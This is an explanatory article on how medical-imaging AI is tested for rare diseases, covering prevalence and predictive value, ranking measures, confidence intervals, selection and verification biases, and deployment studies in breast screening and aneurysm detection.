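By Bayes' rule, a flag from a model with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05, or 18. In a test set that is half positive, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 18 to 1, so the positive predictive value is 95 percent. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the odds for a flagged patient are 18 to 999, and the positive predictive value is 1.8 percent.

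The two figures describe the same model at the same threshold. A developer who reports 95 percent has calculated correctly, but a radiologist who reads that figure will expect 19 out of 20 flags to be right, and far fewer will be. The developer can avoid this by recalculating the positive predictive value for the prevalence at the hospital where the model will be used.

Estimating a model's positive predictive value for a rare disease requires a precise specificity, which takes many unaffected patients to measure. If a model raises no false alarms in 500 unaffected patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for its specificity still runs from about 99.3 to 100 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its positive predictive value could then be anywhere from about 11 to 100 percent. A test set for a rare disease therefore needs many patients with the disease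 and many without it, although those without it are easy to find.

### One X-ray among 1,400

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so raising the share of positive cases in the test set doesn't by itself inflate it. But AUROC can still make a model look better at detecting a rare disease than it would be in hospital use.

On hydropneumothorax, the winning CXR-LT 2026 team had an average precision of 1.000 and the runner-up had 0.013, but this gap probably depends on a single X-ray. *PadChest-GR* lists only two images with hydropneumothorax in the whole collection from which the organisers drew their development and test sets. The organisers split the images to keep the mix of findings similar in the two sets, which would put one hydropneumothorax image in each. The published scores of all six leading teams also match what a single positive test image would produce.

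With one positive image, average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank, and AUROC is the share of the other 1,399 images that the model ranks below it. Readers can therefore estimate where each model ranked the hydropneumothorax X-ray from the scores that Dong and colleagues report.

| Place | Average precision | Implied rank | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.013 | about 77 | 0.95 |
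| 3 | 0.003 | 286–400 | 0.71–0.80 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 6 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 106–117 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 118–133 | 0.91 |

The runner-up has an AUROC of 0.95 because its model ranked the patient's X-ray above 1,323 others, most of which were probably easy to rule out. A threshold low enough to flag the patient would also flag 76 other people. That might be acceptable for software that moves urgent scans up the reading list, but it would be a poor result for software that recommends a procedure.

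The winner's perfect score on hydropneumothorax comes from one patient's X-ray, which is too little to show that its model can recognise the condition. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Yet this X-ray accounts for 3.3 points (0.987/30) of the winner's 10.2-point lead in mean average precision, or about a third.

### Choosing a ranking measure

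Many researchers prefer average precision to AUROC for rare diseases. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image analysis software, says they do so partly because a high average precision ensures a high positive predictive value even when positives are scarce.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common belief that average precision (which the paper calls AUPRC) is generally better than AUROC when positives are rare. It shows mathematically that correcting a mistake in which a positive case ranks just below a negative one raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises average precision more near the top.

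When only one of 1,400 X-rays is positive, average precision and AUROC can change by very different amounts for the same improvement in ranking. If an improved model moves the positive X-ray from rank 2 to rank 1, average precision rises from 0.5 to 1, while AUROC rises by less than 0.001. If the model moves it from rank 1,000 to rank 500, average precision rises by only 0.001, but AUROC rises from 0.29 to 0.64.

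The cases that matter most for safety are often the ones a model scores lowest, such as a rare cancer it can't distinguish from normal tissue. Moving such cases up the ranking barely raises average precision, which a developer may use to choose between versions of the model. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used, and that the measure should give more weight to mistakes among low-scoring cases when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

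They also warn that optimizing for average precision can favor groups where the condition is more common. In one simulation, 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of another had the condition. The researchers repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking of cases and kept whichever change most improved average precision. The ranking improved in the group with more disease but got worse in the other. When they selected changes by AUROC instead, it improved in both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but supported the warning where the difference was larger. None of the four datasets contained medical images, so it is unclear how often this happens in radiology.

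Neither measure shows how many patients a model will miss at the hospital's threshold, as the Adelaide hip fractures illustrated.

### Misleading intervals around an average

An average over findings gives the rare ones a fair weight, but its confidence interval can badly understate the uncertainty about them. The jaw-lesion classifier, for example, missed every tumour in its original test set, so tumour recall would be 0 percent in every test set that the bootstrap draws from it. If the numbers of abscesses, cysts and tumours are held fixed, the interval for balanced accuracy is about 48 to 59 percent, and its width comes entirely from the abscesses and cysts. But if the true recall for tumours were 31 percent, balanced accuracy would be about 64 percent with the other two recalls unchanged.

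The same thing happened with the hydropneumothorax X-ray. Dong and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test images, and if a sample contained no positive image for a finding, they left that finding out of the average. Any given image is absent from about 37 percent of bootstrap samples. In the samples that included the X-ray, the winning model still ranked it first, so no sample included a patient with hydropneumothorax whom that model had missed.

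Excluding hydropneumothorax also lowers the winner's mean average precision from 0.585 to 0.571 and raises the runner-up's from 0.483 to 0.499. This probably helps to explain why the runner-up's interval, 0.473 to 0.543, extends 0.01 below its actual score but 0.06 above it.

André and colleagues found that percentile bootstrap intervals, the kind Dong and colleagues used, were particularly slow to become reliable for average precision averaged over classes. The tasks they tested had at most six classes, so the problem may be worse in the competition, which had 30 findings.

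Confidence intervals for ordinary accuracy needed about 50 test cases to contain the true value roughly 94 percent of the time, while those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Most serious failures occurred on imbalanced test sets, including, at 50 test cases, every failure for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. Measures that give rare classes more weight are more informative about rare diseases, but they need more data.

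### Counts, intervals and subclasses

Many published tests don't provide enough information to check any of this. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference and found that more than half gave no measure of variability and only one reported confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), which also covers that year's classification papers, found that their most common measure was accuracy, which a rare disease affects least. Companies face stricter rules than researchers because the FDA requires confidence intervals in applications for AI devices.

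The most useful result to publish is the confusion matrix, a table of counts with one row for each true diagnosis and one column for each diagnosis the model gave. For the jaw-lesion study, it would show whether the classifier mistook the ten tumours for cysts or for abscesses, errors that could lead to different treatment. STARD 2015, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for diagnostic tests, already recommends a table of this kind. But *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review, found that many of the studies that left the table out had not reported enough figures to reconstruct it.

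Counts are especially valuable for rare diseases because other researchers can add them up. If five hospitals each test the same model on four cases and publish the number detected, researchers can pool the results into a test on 20 cases. AUROCs are harder to combine, and hospitals that leave the disease out of their results because they had only four cases add nothing to the pool.

Each count should come with a confidence interval. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Dental Implant Systems from Two-Dimensional Radiographs* reports intervals for a model that recognises implant brands on X-rays. One brand had only four test images. Its recall interval runs from 0.51 to 1.00, the Wilson interval for four correct answers out of four. The researchers describe such results as indicative rather than definitive, but a reader who saw only "100 percent" could easily mistake this brand for one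 of the model's strengths.

Developers should report sensitivity for each important subclass at the threshold hospitals will use, fixed before the test. They should also report the number of false alarms among unaffected patients and the positive predictive value at a realistic prevalence. For a disease with ten cases, the entry might read "7 of 10 detected, 95 percent interval 35 to 93 percent". This is limited evidence, but it is far more informative than an overall sensitivity of 95 percent.

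The worst result in such a table may be due to chance. Suppose a model's true detection rate is 90 percent in each of 30 subclasses, and the test has ten cases of each. There is about a one in three chance that at least one subclass will show six or fewer detections. A bad result in a small group is a reason to collect more cases of that disease, and to be careful with the model until then.

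## How retrospective test cases differ from patients in practice

Counts and confidence intervals describe how a model did on the patients in the test, but they don't show whether those patients were easier to diagnose than the ones a hospital sees. Stored cases have usually gone through several rounds of selection before a model is tested on them, and each round can change the measured performance.

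| Selection step | Usual error in sensitivity | Usual error in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing clear positives and healthy controls | Too high | Too high |
| Leaving out ambiguous or poor images | Too high | Too high |
| Counting only confirmed cases | Too high | Too low, or almost none |
| Sharing patients or scanners with the training set | Too high | Too high |
| Tuning repeatedly on one test set | Too high if developers tuned for it | Too high if developers tuned for it |
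| Testing on old images | Either direction | Either direction |

### Clear positives and healthy controls

Spectrum bias occurs when test cases are easier, harder or more typical than those in practice. Suppose 60 percent of patients with a disease have obvious signs and 40 percent have subtle ones, and a model detects 95 percent of the obvious cases and 50 percent of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity in practice is 77 percent. If developers find their test cases by searching for reports with a confident diagnosis, 90 percent of the cases might be obvious, and the measured sensitivity would be 90.5 percent.

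Controls can also be too easy. A model that rarely raises false alarms on healthy people may often raise them on patients with an old scar or a harmless cyst. But selecting cases doesn't always inflate a model's results. Suleman and colleagues rated the external test of the neck-fracture model at high risk of bias because it used 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, yet the model's specificity was much worse there than in the original test.

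In breast screening, a model's results depend heavily on which cancers the test set includes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested a model on 13,896 examinations enriched with 1,254 cancers. The model gave its highest score to 92.7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0 percent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening visits. A test set without interval cancers contains only cancers that radiologists found at screening.

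Such a test set can also exaggerate progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent for the older version, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 percent.

Case selection also affects how AI compares with radiologists. The European Society of Breast Imaging's 2025 practice recommendations cite a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies of standard mammograms, with a pooled AUROC of 0.87 versus 0.81. In a reader study, radiologists interpret a chosen set of images under test conditions. When AI was compared with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well.

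### Missing images

Researchers often remove blurred, incomplete or ambiguous images before a test. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of cases on good scans and 40 percent on poor ones. If a tenth of patients have poor scans, its true sensitivity is 85 percent, and a test on good scans alone overstates it by only 5 points. But if a rare lung disease leaves half its patients too breathless to hold still for a good scan, the model's sensitivity for that disease is 65 percent, and the same test overstates it by 25 points.

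A model may also need better images than a radiologist does. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* (2025) repeatedly scanned an artificial head containing three aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). The AI became inconsistent at reduced radiation doses, while neuroradiologists had trouble only at much lower doses. A finding from one artificial head can't show how often this happens in patients, but it is a good reason to keep low-dose scans in the test.

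### Cases that nobody confirmed

Patients usually get a biopsy or a further scan only if someone suspects a disease. Verification bias arises when a patient's chance of getting that confirmation depends on the result of the test under study. If a model's true sensitivity is *s*, and doctors confirm a share *v*₁ of the true cases it flags and a share *v*₀ of those it misses, then

apparent sensitivity = *s* *v*₁ / (*s* *v*₁ + (1 − *s*) *v*₀)

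With a true sensitivity of 60 percent, *v*₁ of 95 percent and *v*₀ of 10 percent, the apparent sensitivity is 93 percent.

The effect on specificity depends on how researchers handle the unconfirmed patients. If they exclude them, the test loses most of the healthy people whom the model correctly did not flag. With the same two shares, a true specificity of 95 percent would appear to be 67 percent. If they count every unconfirmed patient as healthy, specificity hardly changes when the disease is rare, but the apparent sensitivity is still 93 percent.

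Longer follow-up reveals some of the missed cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 British women and counted cancers diagnosed within 39 months.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening visit | 876 | 91.3% |
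| Before the next visit | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next visit, about three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The same model on the same images therefore has a sensitivity of 91 or 54 percent, depending on which cancers count. The lower figure penalizes the model for missing some later cancers that were invisible or did not yet exist at the first visit. It is still the better basis for a comparison with radiologists. If only screen-detected cancers count, radiologists' decisions determine which cancers are in the test, and a model gets no credit for finding one that they overlooked. When all the cancers count, the first radiologist to read each mammogram detected 43.7 percent of them.

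A rare disease that radiologists often overlook is badly exposed to this bias. Its missed cases are in the archive, but with negative labels.

### Leakage and repeated tuning

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training. Suppose a patient with a rare disease has five X-rays, and developers randomly assign 70 percent of all images to training. If one of the five is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99 percent. The model can then recognise the patient by an unusual spine or a pacemaker. Dong and colleagues prevented this in CXR-LT 2026 by removing overlapping patients and examinations from the training data.

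Using images from the same scanners for training and testing is less obviously a mistake, but it can make the test easier, as it seems to have done in the liver study by Pritha and colleagues.

Developers can also overfit a test set that they never train on. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model on the same ten cases, and each version has a true sensitivity of 80 percent. Each version then has an 11 percent chance of detecting all ten cases. If the versions make independent mistakes, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of them detects all ten. The developers may well choose that version and report a sensitivity of 100 percent. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

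CXR-LT 2026 gave its teams many chances to do this during development, when 23 teams made 2,475 submissions and saw their scores immediately. For the final test, the organisers allowed each team at most five submissions and withheld the results. This may partly explain why Sulake's entry did so much worse on the final test than on the development images.

### A threshold from 2016

Scanners, patients and treatment change over the years, so a threshold that worked on stored images can be wrong by the time a hospital uses it. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. The system had flagged 6.5 percent of women in the retrospective study, but it flagged 11.3 percent at one London screening service and 12.3 percent at the other. The first human readers at those services flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent.

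The model ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. Newer equipment may partly explain the higher initial rates. In the retrospective data, the system had flagged 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one.

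In London, the shift caused false alarms, which were easy to notice. A shift in the other direction would have caused missed cancers.

### A higher score at another hospital

Testing at another hospital does not remove these problems. In the zero-shot task of CXR-LT 2026, models had to recognise six findings without labelled examples. The test set had 305 images from PadChest, which also supplied the training images, and 79 from the NIH. All three leading models had a higher mean average precision on the NIH images than on the PadChest images.

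| Place | mAP, PadChest | mAP, NIH | AUROC, PadChest | AUROC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

AUROC fell slightly for the second and third models while mAP rose, which suggests that much of the mAP gain came from the mix of findings.

| Finding | PadChest images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|
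| Scoliosis | 245 (80.3%) | 28 (35.4%) |
| Goitre | 25 (8.2%) | 11 (13.9%) |
| Bulla | 15 (4.9%) | 21 (26.6%) |
| Osteopenia | 13 (4.3%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| Adenopathy | 10 (3.3%) | 15 (19.0%) |
| Infarction | 0 | 3 (3.8%) |

Average precision rises with prevalence, and bulla and adenopathy were more than five times as common in the NIH images as in the PadChest images. If the invented model from the first section, with an AUROC of 0.92, ranked every finding equally well at both hospitals, its mAP would be about 0.61 with the PadChest mix of findings and 0.65 with the NIH mix. The difference in mix could therefore account for up to half of the winner's gain of 0.078.

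Clearer cases might explain the rise in the winner's AUROC, which prevalence can't. The organisers had picked the NIH images by report search and radiologist review, which left out X-rays whose reports didn't mention the finding and those the radiologists found unconvincing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this process may have favoured typical examples. They add that the NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital, whose patients may differ from those elsewhere.

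Other differences probably made the NIH images harder. About 18 percent were front-to-back views, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand, compared with under 2 percent of the PadChest images. Chance may also have affected the results. The 95 percent intervals for the winner's mAP overlap, at 0.371 to 0.538 on PadChest and 0.486 to 0.673 on the NIH images. The NIH set has only one osteopenia image, and ranking it second instead of first would lower mAP by 0.083, more than the difference between the hospitals.

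The higher score would also have made no difference to a hospital that used the competition's fixed threshold, because the winning model detected, on average, about 11 percent of the cases of each finding in both sets.

### Radiologists and rare alerts

In practice, the result depends on how the radiologist responds to the model's output. With the earlier model, which had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would see one correct alert about every 22 working days, along with about 55 false ones. By then, the radiologist might be used to dismissing alerts. In a reader study where half the patients have the disease, nearly every alert is correct, so readers have good reason to take each one seriously.

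Psychologists have repeatedly found that people searching images, even without software, miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists may therefore perform better on the same disease in an enriched reader study than in a clinic.

Radiologists may also search less carefully when the model flags nothing. If the model's sensitivity is *s*, the radiologist accepts a share *a* of its correct alerts, and finds a share *h* of the cases it misses, then

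combined sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 75 percent of cases of a rare disease, and the model finds 10 percent. If the radiologist accepts 95 percent of the model's correct alerts and still finds 75 percent of the cases it misses, the combined sensitivity is 77 percent. If the radiologist is less attentive when there is no alert and finds only 60 percent of those cases, the combined sensitivity is 63.5 percent, which is worse than the radiologist alone. For a common disease that the model detects 90 percent of the time, the same loss of attention would lower the combined sensitivity by only 1.5 points. A hospital could therefore see better results overall while its radiologists miss more cases of the rare disease.

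Some proposed workflows build this reliance in. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal, from a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, for AI to read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of screen-detected cancers. The loss is small on average, but if the model gave a rare cancer type low scores, no radiologist would look at those scans.

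Studies of radiologists working with AI have had mixed results. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a 2025 reader study, the model alone had a sensitivity of 74 percent. Neither junior nor senior radiologists detected significantly more aneurysms with its help, and junior radiologists took 15 seconds longer per case. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* covers an evaluation of software that alerts radiologists to bleeding in the brain. The software improved neither their accuracy nor their speed. Radiologists already detect most such bleeding, so there was little room for improvement.

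### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can help in practice comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to its risk score and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore measured the combined performance of software and radiologists, including any effect of radiologists relying on the software too much.

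*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent with standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These sensitivities account for interval cancers but not cancers found at the next screening, so they aren't comparable with the 54 percent in the British study.

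This is strong evidence, and it concerns a disease with many thousands of training cases. The benefit also extended to women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in this group was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without.

The results by cancer type are less complete. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of types other than the less aggressive luminal A, and the control group had 59. This difference is encouraging, but again chance could explain it.

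Even this trial is too small to assess AI on rare cancers. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. A type that makes up 1 percent of breast cancers would have had about four cases in each group.

### Aneurysms in routine scans

A 2026 study at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, tested Aidoc's aneurysm software on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the software ran during routine care, but radiologists read the scans without seeing its results. The software detected 84.6 percent of the aneurysms, and the radiologists detected 71.8 percent. When radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for the software.

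O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* that the software found 55 aneurysms that radiologists had missed and missed 30 that radiologists had found. The published percentages fit a total of 195 scans with aneurysms.

| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 110 | 55 |
| Software missed it | 30 | Not counted |

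The empty cell, for aneurysms that both the software and the radiologists missed, is a case of verification bias and makes both sensitivities too high. If the two missed aneurysms independently, the cell would contain about 55 × 30/110, or 15, and the sensitivities would be 79 percent for the software and 67 percent for the radiologists. The number is probably higher, because tiny aneurysms are hard for both to detect. These missed aneurysms don't affect the comparison, however, because the software still found 165 and the radiologists 140.

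AuntMinnie's *AANS* describes a test of another company's product on 11,694 consecutive scans, with the same limitation. The software, the radiologists or both flagged 1,206 scans, and a review confirmed aneurysms in 524. The software had found 460 of these and the radiologists 372. These counts leave out any aneurysms in the other 10,488 scans.

The software's value at Northwell also differed between inpatients and outpatients. Among inpatients, it found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. On its website, Aidoc reports better figures from a retrospective study, with a sensitivity of 96.4 percent and a positive predictive value of 90.6 percent. The two studies may differ in patients and software version as well as design, so the gap can't be attributed to retrospective bias alone.

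The radiologists at Northwell didn't see the software's results, so with its help they would have found all 55 additional aneurysms only if they had accepted every correct alert. A Chinese trial should measure more directly what AI adds. Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a plan to assign more than 6,450 patients at 21 hospitals to real or sham AI without telling the radiologists which is being used. If 5 percent of the patients have an aneurysm, as at Northwell, each group will include about 160 patients with aneurysms.

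At that prevalence, aneurysms are much more common than most conditions that models have trouble learning. Few prospective studies report separate results for a truly rare finding, and most would have too few cases for those results to be useful.

### Testing before use

A silent trial runs a model on current patients but withholds its output from the staff. The London and Northwell studies both did this. It can reveal a bad threshold, scans that the software can't process and the real number of false alarms, without putting patients at risk. Because radiologists don't see the alerts, it can't show how they will react to them.

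Enrolling consecutive patients prevents researchers from choosing clear cases, but it yields few cases of rare diseases. Screening detected 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London trial. A disease present in 1 in 10,000 patients would probably have appeared once or not at all in a group that size.

Hospitals therefore need a separate test set for each rare disease that would be dangerous to miss. The best source is a disease registry or pathology archive. Researchers can take every patient with a confirmed diagnosis over, say, ten years and run the model on the scan that preceded the diagnosis, whether or not the radiologist noticed anything at the time. This includes subtle and overlooked cases, though not patients whose disease was never diagnosed. Researchers can then measure sensitivity on these cases and the false alarm rate on the consecutive patients.

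Researchers should also check some of the scans that nobody flagged. Northwell had about 3,600 of these. If 15 contained an aneurysm, an expert review of 500 chosen at random would find about two, enough to show that the problem exists. If a disease affects only 1 in 10,000 patients, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no cases. For such a rare disease, the only practical way to find missed cases is to link the scans to later diagnoses in health records or cancer registries, which can take years.

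### Monitoring and regulation

After release, a hospital can quickly detect a rise in false alarms. In the last four weeks of the London trial, about 1,400 women a week had a mammogram. If the share flagged rose from 6 to 12 percent, the weekly number would rise from 84 to 168. A fall in sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent would be much harder to see, because there were only about 11 cancers a week and the number found would drop from ten to eight. Kelly and colleagues saw so much weekly variation that they warn such changes are difficult to detect. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 women, the same sites would see one case every seven weeks and need almost three years to collect 20.

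Regulators require some of these checks. The FDA's rules for radiology software that detects or diagnoses disease call for enough test cases from important groups of patients and types of image to estimate performance in each. Developers can instead limit what they claim the software detects. *FDA Clears CTA-Based AI Software for Brain Aneurysm Detection and Follow-Up* (Hall, 2026) describes a product that looks for saccular (pouch-shaped) aneurysms larger than 3 mm. That is a reasonable limit if hospitals know about it, but a radiologist who sees no alert may forget that the software isn't meant to find smaller aneurysms or ones of another shape.

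The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on their products after release and to report serious incidents. The AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, once those provisions apply. US manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices.

Incident reports are a poor way to find missed rare diseases. When a model overlooks a tumour, the software appears to work normally. If the radiologist overlooks it too, the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital, where the doctors may not know that the first hospital used AI. A regulator could instead require manufacturers to test each new version on a registry of rare cases that the manufacturers can't see or train on. An independent body would have to hold the images and add new cases regularly, since developers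 could otherwise tune their products to the results.
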